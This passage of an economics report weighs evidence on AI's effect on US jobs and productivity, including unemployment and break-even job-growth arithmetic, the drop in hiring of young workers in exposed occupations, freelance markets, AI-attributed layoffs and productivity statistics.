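Part of the explanation is that the two figures come from different surveys. The payroll figure comes from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies and has a margin of error of plus or minus 122,000, so payrolls might have risen by as much as 116,000 or fallen by as much as 128,000. The household survey showed 22,000 more people in work and 178,000 fewer in the labour force, so 200,000 fewer were unemployed. Rainey writes that economists consider this the "wrong reason" for a fall in unemployment, since people had stopped looking for jobs instead of finding them. However, the Bureau says that a monthly change in employment in the household survey has to reach about 650,000 to be statistically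 significant. A change of 178,000 in the labour force is too small to show much about why people were leaving it.

Payrolls also vary widely from month to month. *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (Brown, 2026) reports that they fell by 156,000 in February and rose by 214,000 in March. Averages are more useful, and the economy added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over the three months to November. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says this is enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is close to zero.

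#### The break-even number of jobs

The break-even rate is the number of jobs an economy must add each month to keep its unemployment rate steady. It depends mainly on how fast the labour force grows. If the labour force grows by 100,000 people in a month and unemployment is 4 percent, the economy must add about 96,000 jobs to keep the rate the same. If the labour force doesn't grow, the rate can hold steady without any new jobs.

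For most of the past decade, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the rule of thumb was 100,000 to 150,000 jobs a month. Lichtenberg gives newer estimates from the Dallas Fed (the Federal Reserve's regional bank in Dallas), the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, and Bank of America's research arm, BofA:

| Estimate | Earlier break-even rate | Recent break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas Fed | 250,000 a month (2023) | −3,000 a month (August–December 2025) |
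| Oxford Economics | More than 200,000 a month (2022–23) | 50,000 a month (August 2026) |
| BofA | 75,000 a month (2024) | 20,000 a month (late 2026) |

The economy can lose jobs without unemployment rising. Federal Reserve economists wrote in the spring that monthly job growth was now almost as likely to be negative as positive, even in a healthy economy, according to Axios' *The labor market's new norm swings between job gains and losses* (2026).

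Most of the recent variation in the break-even rate comes from unauthorised immigration, according to the Dallas Fed. In the second half of 2025, about 55,000 more unauthorised immigrants left the country each month than entered it. Ageing also reduces the number of jobs needed. In October, the population aged 16 and over, excluding people in institutions and the armed forces, grew by 128,000. At the national participation rate of 61.9 percent, that would have added about 79,000 people to the labour force. But if retirements lowered the participation rate by only 0.02 points a month, they would remove about 55,000 people from the labour force, and the economy would need only about 23,000 new jobs.

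This makes it hard to measure employers' demand for labour from the unemployment rate. If break-even job growth were still 250,000 a month, as the Dallas Fed estimated for 2023, adding only 47,000 jobs a month would leave about 2.4 million more people unemployed after a year and raise the unemployment rate by about 1.4 percentage points. In 2026, the same job growth keeps the unemployment rate steady or lets it fall. AI could have reduced demand for workers while retirement and lower immigration reduced their supply, and the unemployment rate would look much the same as if neither had happened.

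Wage growth is partial evidence of whether demand for labour has weakened too. If employers wanted as many workers as before and fewer were available, we would expect wages to rise faster. But average hourly earnings rose only 3.0 percent over the year to November, the slowest pace since May 2021, while inflation was close to 4 percent. This suggests that demand has weakened, though Berger's figure for the latest three months is higher, at an annual rate of 3.65 percent. Weaker demand need not be due to AI. Immigrants are customers as well as workers, so a fall in immigration reduces both the demand for labour and the supply of it.

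### Is the labour force shrinking?

Rainey reports that the labour force shrank by a million people over the past year, but Berger argues that it probably has not shrunk at all. If a million people had stopped working or looking for work, AI would be one obvious possible cause.

The disagreement is about how the Bureau turns its sample into national totals. It scales up the survey answers to match the Census Bureau's population estimate. Each January it adopts a new estimate but does not revise the official figures for earlier months, so the reported labour force can jump even if nobody has joined or left it. The Bureau also publishes an experimental series that smooths out the latest jump. In that series, the labour force *grew* by 337,000 over the year, after growing by more than a million the year before.

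The Bureau's analysis supports Berger's account. The share of people in the labour force appeared to fall by 0.62 points between March 2025 and March 2026, but new population estimates accounted for 0.4 points of that. The remaining 0.22 points were less than the 0.36 needed for statistical significance. It is therefore a mistake to compare November's total with the previous year's without adjusting for the new estimates. Berger acknowledges that the next population estimates, due within weeks, could still show that the labour force shrank.

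AI could displace many workers with almost no rise in the unemployment rate if those workers left the labour force. If a million more people lost their jobs and all looked for work, unemployment would rise from 4.0 to 4.6 percent, but if they all gave up looking, it would rise only to about 4.05 percent.

The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is a better measure of such departures. It falls when someone in this group loses work, whether or not they look for another job, and students and retirement affect it less than they affect the figure for all adults. If a million people in this group lost their jobs and didn't find new ones, it would fall by about 0.8 percentage points. It was 80.7 percent in November, unchanged from October, and in July Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory described it as near its highest level in decades. AI has therefore probably not put large numbers of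 mid-career people out of work altogether. The measure leaves out older workers, such as a 60-year-old translator who retires early for lack of commissions.

### Would a million lost jobs be visible?

Suppose AI displaces an extra million people a year, and each of them looks for work for five months before finding it. At any time, the number of additional unemployed people is:

1,000,000 × 5/12 ≈ 417,000

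The labour force is about 170.5 million, so the unemployment rate would be about 0.24 points higher than without AI. It would rise by about 0.05 points a month for five months, and each monthly rise would be far below the 0.21 points needed in the Bureau's example. The full effect would be about half as large as the fall in unemployment over the past year. If AI displaced a million people during that year, the rate would have fallen to about 3.8 percent without it, but nobody could tell that from the published figure of 4.0 percent.

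Five months is a reasonable guess for the length of the search. Unemployed people in October had been looking for work for an average of 27 weeks, but half had been looking for less than 12. These searches were still in progress, so the figures don't show exactly how long a complete search takes. The table gives the increase in the unemployment rate under other assumptions.

| People displaced each year | Three-month search | Five-month search | Twelve-month search |
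|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.15 points | 0.24 points | 0.59 points |
| 3 million | 0.44 points | 0.73 points | 1.76 points |
| 10 million | 1.5 points | 2.4 points | 5.9 points |

A million people a year is more than the job losses American executives expect from AI. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, they expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 1.2 percent over three years, which is about 640,000 jobs a year if applied to all US payrolls. Even if every lost job meant a layoff and each laid-off worker searched for five months, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.16 percentage points, so the executives' forecast could come true without a noticeable change in the rate.

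### Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 percent

Much larger job losses would show up clearly in the unemployment rate. At 10 percent unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be looking for work, 10 million more than now. That increase is more than thirty times the survey's margin of error. In the decade to 2015, which included the worst recession since the 1930s, the number of unemployed people ranged from about 7 million to 15 million.

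Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could push the unemployment rate to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, according to Lichtenberg. At 20 percent, about 34 million people would be unemployed. The earliest date in his forecast passed in May 2026 with the rate still between 4.1 and 4.3 percent, and the rate has fallen slightly since. But the forecast runs until May 2030, so it hasn't failed yet.

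To reach even 10 percent by then, the rate would have to rise by an average of 0.14 points a month from November 2026. A single rise of that size would be within the survey's margin of error, but six months of such rises would add up to almost 0.9 points. Forecasters don't expect anything like this in the next year. Carbonaro reports that the Congressional Budget Office predicts a rate of 4.5 percent for 2027, and McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. If the rate is 4.5 percent at the end of 2027, it will have to rise by 5.5 points in less than two and a half years for Amodei to be right.

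His forecast also depends on how long displaced people stay unemployed. If each took five months to find work, AI would have to displace about 24 million people a year, or about 15 percent of all American workers, to keep an extra 10 million unemployed. If each took two years, 5 million a year would be enough. Unemployment of 10 percent is therefore much more plausible if AI also takes the jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into, or if those workers need years to retrain.

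### What 4.0 percent rules out

An unemployment rate of 4.0 percent rules out the possibility that AI has suddenly replaced many millions of people who are still looking for work. The Bureau's figures on why people are unemployed put a rough limit on how many such people there could be. In October, about 1.7 million unemployed people had permanently lost their previous jobs, almost the same number as in June. Even if AI had caused all those losses, they would amount to only 1 percent of the labour force.

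The unemployment rate doesn't count people who lost a job to AI and have since found a worse one. An accountant who now works in a warehouse for half the pay still counts as employed, as does a translator who keeps her clients only by charging what a machine would cost. The rate may also stay the same when firms stop hiring, as in the earlier example where separations fell too. Hiring of young people and office workers is therefore a better indicator of early displacement than the national rate. A low rate also doesn't show whether AI has abilities that firms haven't yet put to use.

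This weakens the argument that low unemployment shows AGI doesn't exist. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, someone who gave even odds that a cheap, widely available AGI existed lowered their belief to about 10 percent on learning that there was no broad displacement. A low unemployment rate is weaker evidence than that. Suppose half of all cases of broad displacement would leave the rate near 4 percent, because people took worse jobs, stopped looking, or never got hired. The chance of seeing such a rate would then be 55 percent if the AGI existed and 97.5 percent if it didn't, so the person's belief should fall only to about 36 percent. The more jobs an AGI would take, the less likely the rate would be to stay near 4 percent, and the closer the person's belief should get to 10 percent.

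## Evidence from exposed occupations, young workers and hiring

National totals can hide large losses in a small group, so economists compare "exposed" occupations, where AI could do much of the work, with occupations where it could do little. The best-known comparison finds that employment of young Americans in exposed occupations has fallen substantially relative to less exposed ones since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Other comparisons find no extra unemployment in exposed occupations, and none has shown how much of the young workers' loss is due to AI.

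### How the comparisons work

Researchers give each occupation a score for its exposure to AI. Some scores are based on how much a language model could help with each task, others on the tasks people actually bring to a model such as Claude. They then sort the occupations into groups, usually five, and follow employment, pay or unemployment in each. If the groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate, any gap that opens after AI arrives measures AI's effect.

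Comparing exposed occupations with others cancels out shocks that hit both groups equally. If a recession cut employment by 3 percent everywhere, the national total would fall, but the gap between the two groups' employment changes would stay at zero. The method therefore also misses any effect AI has on all occupations alike. If AI cut employment by 5 percent in the exposed group and 2 percent in the other, researchers would see a gap of 3 percentage points and might conclude that the second group had lost nothing.

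The gap can also overstate job losses. Suppose the exposed occupations and the others each have 1,000 workers, and AI causes 50 people to move from the first group to the second. Employment falls by 5 percent in the exposed occupations and rises by 5 percent in the others, which makes a 10-point gap even though nobody is out of work.

Exposed occupations also differ from the rest in ways unrelated to AI. Many are office jobs that require a degree, so other changes that affected office workers or graduates after 2022 can look like effects of AI. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) also points out that a high exposure score does not necessarily mean job losses.

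### Young workers in payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds employed in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three-fifths grew by about 10 percent. If the exposed group had grown at the same rate, it would have reached 110 percent of its November 2022 level instead of 89 percent, a shortfall of about 19 percent. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent.

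Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement. Employment rose by about 6 percent across their sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 percent of them worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022. The whole employment shortfall among these young workers is therefore at most 1.2 percent of jobs in the sample, so it could easily go unnoticed in a national total.

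By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in data up to July 2025 and has since widened to 19 percent. The first version of the study reported 13 percent for that date, but that figure was adjusted for changes at individual firms, so comparing it with 19 percent would exaggerate the increase. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* now publishes updated figures.

The loss of jobs for young workers in highly exposed occupations comes from firms hiring fewer newcomers to those occupations. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one study with suggestive evidence of extra layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California, but they find no such pattern in their own records.

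#### Replacing workers or helping them

Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether people hand a task over to the model or work on it together. The decline in young workers' employment is concentrated in occupations where people commonly hand tasks over. An occupation one standard deviation above the average in how often people do this had about 10 percentage points less growth in young workers' employment. The effect shrinks with age and is close to zero for people over 40. Where people mainly work with the model, employment is flat or rising.

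Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is best at replacing formal knowledge, the kind people can write down and teach, such as accounting rules. New graduates have mostly this kind of knowledge, while older workers also know things from experience, such as which clients pay late. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on formal knowledge, but that pattern is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for education. The link between experience-based knowledge and job growth among older workers remains significant after the same adjustment.

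#### Pay

Starting salaries for young workers show no clear relationship to exposure. People in exposed occupations who stayed at the same firm got slightly smaller raises, but the difference was small compared with the gap in employment. The records cover only base pay, so they would miss a cut in bonuses.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, find almost the reverse. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 for the asset manager Apollo and found no effect on employment, but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations where people used Claude heavily. The decline was 24.3 percent for service workers, while top earners showed no significant effect. This pattern is odd for a technology used mostly for office work. Low-paid workers got unusually large raises when employers were short of staff after the pandemic, so some of the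 later slowdown may reflect the end of that shortage.

### What else could explain the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether the gap among young workers shrinks when they account for other differences between occupations. The table gives their estimates for the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms with continuous records since 2018. The ranges come from the published standard errors.

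| Difference between occupations taken into account | Estimated gap | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points | 10 to 26 |
| Remote work | 15.2 points | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points | −1 to 20 |
| All three | 8.0 points | −3 to 19 |

Rising interest rates are a plausible alternative explanation because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates include construction, which has little exposure to AI, and accounting for this sensitivity barely changes the result. The check is imperfect because the measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods.

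A tax change in 2022 also made software development more expensive, because American firms could no longer deduct all its costs at once. But the gap remains when technology firms and programmers are excluded, which suggests that the tax change is not the main cause. The gap also appears in jobs that are hard to do from home, the more exposed of which include bank teller and receptionist. This counts against outsourcing to cheaper countries as the explanation, since outsourcing should mainly affect work that people can do from anywhere. Using online profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce the result with payroll records.

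Firms also hired too many office workers during the pandemic. Relative to the least exposed occupations, young people's employment in the most exposed ones rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. Roughly 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, which was gone by late 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level, so the end of over-hiring can't easily explain them.

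Education is the most serious problem. Accounting for the share of workers with a degree halves the estimate and leaves it barely distinguishable from zero. If graduates have done badly for some other reason, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is the better one. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, accounting for education removes part of AI's effect. Graduates make up at most 35 percent of workers in every occupation in the least exposed fifth, so the data can't easily separate these two explanations.

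The timing also fits poorly with the AI explanation, since the models of 2022 could not do much of a junior employee's work. *What is really happening to jobs*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the interest rate rises but before ChatGPT's release. It also notes that with extra controls, the Canaries researchers found no notable decline among entry-level workers until 2024. The review treats AI as a more plausible cause from 2024 on, when the models were better and more firms used them.

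#### A bigger gap at ADP's customers than in the country

The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed, and the difference could be due to chance. The gap in the ADP data was 13.2 points over a comparable period.

The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ on education, health care and public administration, where the government survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the exposed occupations. The Census Bureau revised the survey's population weights in 2024, which explains some of the difference. ADP's sample also contains few firms with fewer than ten employees, so some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at small or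 new firms. The 19 percent figure therefore shouldn't be applied to the whole country, but the losses in white-collar industries don't seem to be limited to ADP's customers.

### What happened to new graduates

If firms are hiring fewer beginners, recent graduates should be affected first. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by how exposed their college subjects are to AI. For the most exposed, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into industries that pay less. Palmer (2026) writes in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* that the job market for graduates in computer science and related subjects is as hard as in a major recession.

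The earnings figure includes losses that a count of jobs would leave out, such as when a computer science graduate manages a shop for less than she would have earned as a programmer. The results don't prove that AI is the cause, because technology firms' earlier over-hiring would hurt the same graduates.

### Why exposed workers are not more often unemployed

Anthropic's Peter McCrory looked at unemployment instead of employment and, according to Lichtenberg, found no relative rise among people in jobs with many tasks that Claude automates. SIEPR's review reports a similar result for a different exposure score, with the unemployment rate rising since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. McCrory has also found that hiring of young people into highly exposed roles weakened over the past year, which he considers consistent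 with the Canaries study.

Both findings can be true because of how statisticians assign unemployed people to occupations. They normally use a person's last job, so a graduate who has never worked doesn't belong to any occupation. If an accounting firm stops hiring beginners, the unemployed beginners don't count as unemployed accountants. Comparing unemployment rates between occupations would show layoffs of accountants, but there seem to have been few. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 percent in early 2026, which SIEPR says was 1.6 points higher than three years earlier.

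#### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing whole professions, these shares should change unusually fast. SIEPR cites the Budget Lab's October 2025 report among its evidence that employment in highly exposed occupations has been fairly stable. Microsoft also cites the Budget Lab as evidence that total employment has been steady since 2022, though Microsoft sells AI and so has an interest in reassuring people.

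Such a measure would hardly change in response to the losses in the payroll records. Suppose an occupation employs 5 percent of all workers, a tenth of them under 26, and the number of young workers falls by a fifth. The occupation shrinks by 2 percent, and its share of all workers falls from 5 percent to 4.9 percent. If firms hire a few more experienced people at the same time, the share doesn't change.

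#### Danish workers who use AI

Humlum and Vestergaard used Danish records to study workers and workplaces that adopt AI. According to SIEPR, they found that AI changed workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but not yet their employment, hours or earnings. However, people need a job to use AI at work, so following AI users is a poor way to find people whom firms never hired.

The newer Danish study by Bonin and colleagues followed firms, so it could count these missing recruits, and it found less hiring at small adopters. By contrast, SIEPR reports on a third study, in which employment at American firms that adopted business versions of AI grew by 10 percent in the next two years, mostly at those that spent the most on AI per employee. But growing firms may be quicker to buy new software, so we can't infer much about AI's effect from their growth after adoption without knowing how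 fast they were growing before.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies job-market data, and RAISE US, co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, looked at all white-collar employment instead of comparing exposure groups. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, but would have 33.4 million if their number had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. The researchers say the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired.

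The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the assumed trend. The projection runs for about seven years after 2019, so small differences in annual growth add up. If white-collar employment without AI would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly than the trend, the shortfall is only about 400,000. If the difference is two-thirds of a point, there is no shortfall. Slower growth is plausible, since retirement and lower immigration have reduced the supply of workers. But the years from 2005 to 2019 include a severe recession, and a trend based only on the recovery would probably be steeper and make the shortfall larger.

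White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. This fall doesn't depend on any trend, but April 2023 came soon after the pandemic hiring boom, so some of those white-collar jobs might have disappeared even without AI. The researchers mention interest rates and the end of over-hiring as possible causes, although their subtitle refers to AI "narrowing the first rung of office careers".

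Their data on job advertisements are more closely tied to AI. In the year to June 2026, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021 in industries where AI use is widespread. It hardly changed across the broader economy. A general fall in advertising would not by itself lower this share, so employers in those industries had shifted away from beginners, as the payroll records also suggest. The shift is modest, though. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20 percent of advertisements, their share would have fallen to between 18.4 and 19.4 percent.

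### Freelance work, where replacement should be easiest

A client can replace a freelancer with AI by not posting the next job, without having to dismiss anyone or wait for a resignation. This is why the researchers Reshef and Hui studied freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork soon after ChatGPT appeared. In WashU Olin's *Study* (2023), Hui says "there is little friction in this marketplace", so the effects of a new technology should show up sooner. They found that freelance writers and editors on Upwork lost both work and income.

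In a later and longer study, Siddiq and Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through almost 2.3 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7 percent. A freelancer's education, work history and client ratings also became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Clients may have decided that a cheap freelancer with AI is nearly as good as an expensive one. If so, AI can make experience less valuable without doing the whole job.

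Counts of job postings show larger falls. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports the data firm Vollna's analysis of more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025. Postings fell in 11 of 12 categories, including by 32 percent in writing and 20 percent in translation. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less.

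In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent and all postings by 19.1 percent. Entry-level work made up less than 9 percent of postings in 2025, so the rest must have fallen by about 18 percent. Postings alone don't show whether this broad decline happened because AI is replacing freelancers at every level or because clients are leaving for other platforms or have less money to spend.

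OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, puts more emphasis on new work. It finds that demand is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) finds that these projects are bigger but pay about the same per hour. For the same kind of work in the same month, fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher on AI-related postings, but hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher. AI-related hourly contracts also involved about 41 percent more hours in their first 90 days.

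These differences between postings don't measure AI's effect, because clients with large projects may be more likely to ask for AI skills. The comparison also omits jobs that clients never posted because ChatGPT did them. OpenAI sells ChatGPT and Upwork earns fees on freelancers' work, so both companies have an incentive to emphasize new demand.

Writing jobs fell even though the best AI agent could complete only 2.5 percent of the Upwork projects in the Remote Labor Index in late 2025. The index consists largely of visual, audio and technical work, where AI was much weaker than at writing. AI can also displace freelancers without matching the quality of their work, because clients may accept lower quality when it costs almost nothing. A shop owner might prefer a passable free translation to an excellent one for $200, though the free one would count as a failure in the index.

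### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. *GAGI* (Kandasamy, 2026) collects the firm's figures for cuts attributed to AI, which became a separate category in May 2023.

| Period | Announced cuts blamed on AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 (from May) | 4,247 | 0.6 percent |
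| 2024 | 12,742 | 1.7 percent |
| 2025 | 54,836 | 4.5 percent |
| January–March 2026 | 27,645 | 12.7 percent |

In March 2026, AI was the most common reason employers gave for the job cuts they announced. But companies may not carry out announced cuts in full, and nobody checks the reasons they give. A chief executive who hired too many people in 2021 would rather tell investors that AI has made the firm more efficient than admit the mistake. SIEPR reports that industry leaders and economists are sceptical of such claims, and that some firms seem to be cutting staff to pay for AI investments. If so, AI led to those layoffs without doing the workers' jobs. Microsoft adds that some technology firms may be laying people off because of what they expect AI to be able to do. Such cuts reflect managers' expectations and are poor evidence of what AI can already do.

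The figures can also be too low. An employer that leaves a vacancy unfilled doesn't announce a job cut, and human resources executives told researchers that AI's effects were more evident in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs. Announced cuts blamed on AI totaled 99,470 up to March 2026, about 7 percent of the 1.5 million white-collar jobs that Burning Glass considers missing.

Polling workers doesn't settle how many people have lost jobs to AI. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) describes a poll of 1,250 employed Americans, in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI, 6 percent had taken a role AI created, and 9 percent had been promoted because of AI. Three percent of roughly 160 million workers would be 4.8 million people, almost fifty times the number in the announcements. Laid-off workers may not know why they lost their jobs any better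 than the public does. The poll also left out anyone who had lost a job to AI and not found another.

### Do the findings conflict?

Most of the disagreement disappears if we ask what each measure would show if firms stopped hiring beginners but kept everyone else.

| Measure | Effect of a freeze on hiring beginners |
|---|---|
| Young people's employment in exposed occupations | Falls clearly |
| Entry-level share of job advertisements | Falls clearly |
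| Unemployment rate of exposed occupations | Barely changes, because beginners have no previous occupation |
| Occupational mix | Changes slowly, because beginners are few |
| Earnings and hours of workers who use AI | No direct change |
| Layoffs blamed on AI | No change |

The first two measures have fallen. The others mostly show little change, except for layoff announcements, which are the least reliable measure. A fall in junior hiring would produce roughly this pattern, whether or not AI caused it, so the steady unemployment rates McCrory found don't refute the Canaries study.

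Some of the findings contradict each other. Edlich and Slok find an effect on pay and none on employment, while the payroll records show an effect on employment and none on pay. The results also differ on which firms are affected. ADP's sample leans towards large employers, but Bonin and colleagues found that Danish adopters with 100 or more full-time staff lost no jobs relative to their earlier trend. Denmark may differ from the United States, or large American firms may have cut junior hiring for reasons other than AI.

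AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some American office jobs. It is hard to find another explanation that fits all three findings: the link with automated tasks, the difference between age groups, and a gap that kept widening long after interest rates peaked. The size of the effect is much less certain. Accounting for education, remote work and interest rates together lowers the best estimate from 18 points to 8, and zero remains possible.

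### What a junior hiring gap implies about AI's abilities

If AI did cause the gap, a narrow system could have done so by drafting routine reports, answering standard customer questions and writing simple code. Employers often give these tasks to beginners because a senior colleague can check the work quickly. A firm might then need two juniors instead of three, even if the AI couldn't do any junior's whole job. An AGI might have the same effect in its first years on the market, because firms would try it on easily checked work before trusting it with anything else. Since either kind of system could produce the gap, it should hardly change anyone's belief that AGI exists.

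The gap is even weaker evidence about the newest models, because the payroll data end in June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out. Much of the decline happened when the available models were ones that nobody now considers close to AGI. If AI caused the decline, models with only modest ability were enough to make some beginners less worth hiring.

Data from the next few years should be more informative. If AI can replace only routine junior work, the gap should stop growing once firms have automated that work, and experienced workers should keep their jobs. If AI is becoming general, job losses should spread to senior staff and to occupations where people now use it as an assistant, and firms should start laying people off as well as hiring fewer.

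Rising employment losses among people in their late twenties would not be enough to show that AI can do more than a beginner's work. Someone whom no firm hired at 23 in 2023 turned 26 in 2026, so a drop in hiring beginners later leaves fewer experienced workers, even if AI doesn't improve. Layoffs of people who already have ten years' experience would be much stronger evidence.

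## What productivity statistics can and cannot show

Employment figures would not reflect an AI that made every worker better at their job but replaced nobody. A bookkeeper who uses AI to serve twice as many clients in the same hours still counts as one employed bookkeeper. Economists therefore also look for AI's effects in productivity, which compares an economy's output with the labour and equipment it uses. Productivity should also rise if AI replaces people, because firms then need fewer hours of work for the same output.

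### Labour productivity and TFP

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it by dividing an index of inflation-adjusted output by an index of hours worked by employees, the self-employed and unpaid family workers (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). If output grows by 3 percent and hours by 1 percent, labour productivity grows by about 2 percent.

*US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (Times of Oman, 2026) reports that American labour productivity was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. That is a clear improvement, but it only brings growth back to about the 2.1 percent average since 1947.

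Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment or hire more experienced staff. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is meant to exclude these effects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) divides output by a combined index of labour and capital, weighting each by its share of total costs. TFP growth is the output growth that changes in this index don't account for, and it includes the effects of new technology, better management and any errors in the other figures. The table splits labour productivity growth into its parts, in percentage points.

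| Source of growth | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour worked | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Changes in workers' age, education and sex | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Labour productivity (total, rounded) | 3.0 | 2.2 |

So TFP growth nearly halved in a year when AI use was spreading.

### Data centres count as output

When a company buys American-made equipment for a data centre, the statistics count it as investment, which is part of output, even if the data centre never does anything useful. Suppose a chip designer with 1,000 employees earns an extra $1 billion from selling chips to data centres, after paying its foreign manufacturers. That is $1 million per employee, far more than most businesses produce, so national output per hour rises before anyone has used the chips.

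Oxford Economics' *US AI Tracker* (2026) estimates that AI spending added 0.4 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2025. Businesses produce about 77 percent of GDP, so if all the extra output came from them and took no extra hours of work, it would have added about 0.5 points to labour productivity growth, nearly a quarter of the total. The true contribution is probably smaller, because some of the extra output, such as construction, takes extra hours of work.

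TFP partly corrects for this because it counts servers in use as capital. If the servers produce little, output grows more slowly than the combined inputs, and TFP falls. Hiring Lab concludes from the 2025 figures that capital spending, including on AI, supported labour productivity, while efficiency gains contributed less than the year before. But the Bureau's estimate of capital for the latest year is preliminary and uses 6 types of asset instead of the usual 90. In 2024, the latest year with full detail, computers and similar equipment contributed less to capital growth than in either of the two previous years.

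### Noisy and revised figures

In the first three quarters of 2026, labour productivity grew at annual rates of 0.8, 2.1 and 3.6 percent. Meanwhile, growth over the previous twelve months slowed from about 3 percent to 2.1 percent, because two very strong quarters in 2025 dropped out of that window. An annual rate shows how much productivity would grow if one quarter's pace lasted all year, so it also multiplies that quarter's errors by about four.

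The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labor productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4 percent in its first two estimates, then raised it to 2.1 percent in November. In March 2026, it lowered its estimates of hours worked for six quarters in a row without changing output, which raised its estimates of output per hour (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). It also raised its estimate of total factor productivity growth for private businesses in 2024 from 1.3 to 1.5 percent, and then to 1.6 percent by March 2026.

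Britain has a similar problem. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report in *Q3 2026* that British productivity rose by 2.5 percent over the year, but the result depends on the source used for hours worked. The labour force survey, which statisticians used to rely on, shows more hours than payroll records do, and therefore slower productivity growth.

### How large an effect to expect

Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten, gives a simple estimate of how much a saving on some tasks helps the whole economy:

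economy-wide gain ≈ share of costs affected × saving on those costs

If a firm spends $50 of its $1,000 budget on tasks whose cost AI cuts by a tenth, it saves $5, or 0.5 percent of its budget. The theorem applies the same arithmetic to the whole economy.

Acemoglu used this rule in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) to argue that AI's effects would be modest. He estimated that AI would affect about 4.6 percent of tasks over ten years and reduce their cost by about 14.4 percent, which gives a gain of 0.66 percent, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The Bureau's revisions to TFP for 2024 were more than four times as large as that annual effect.

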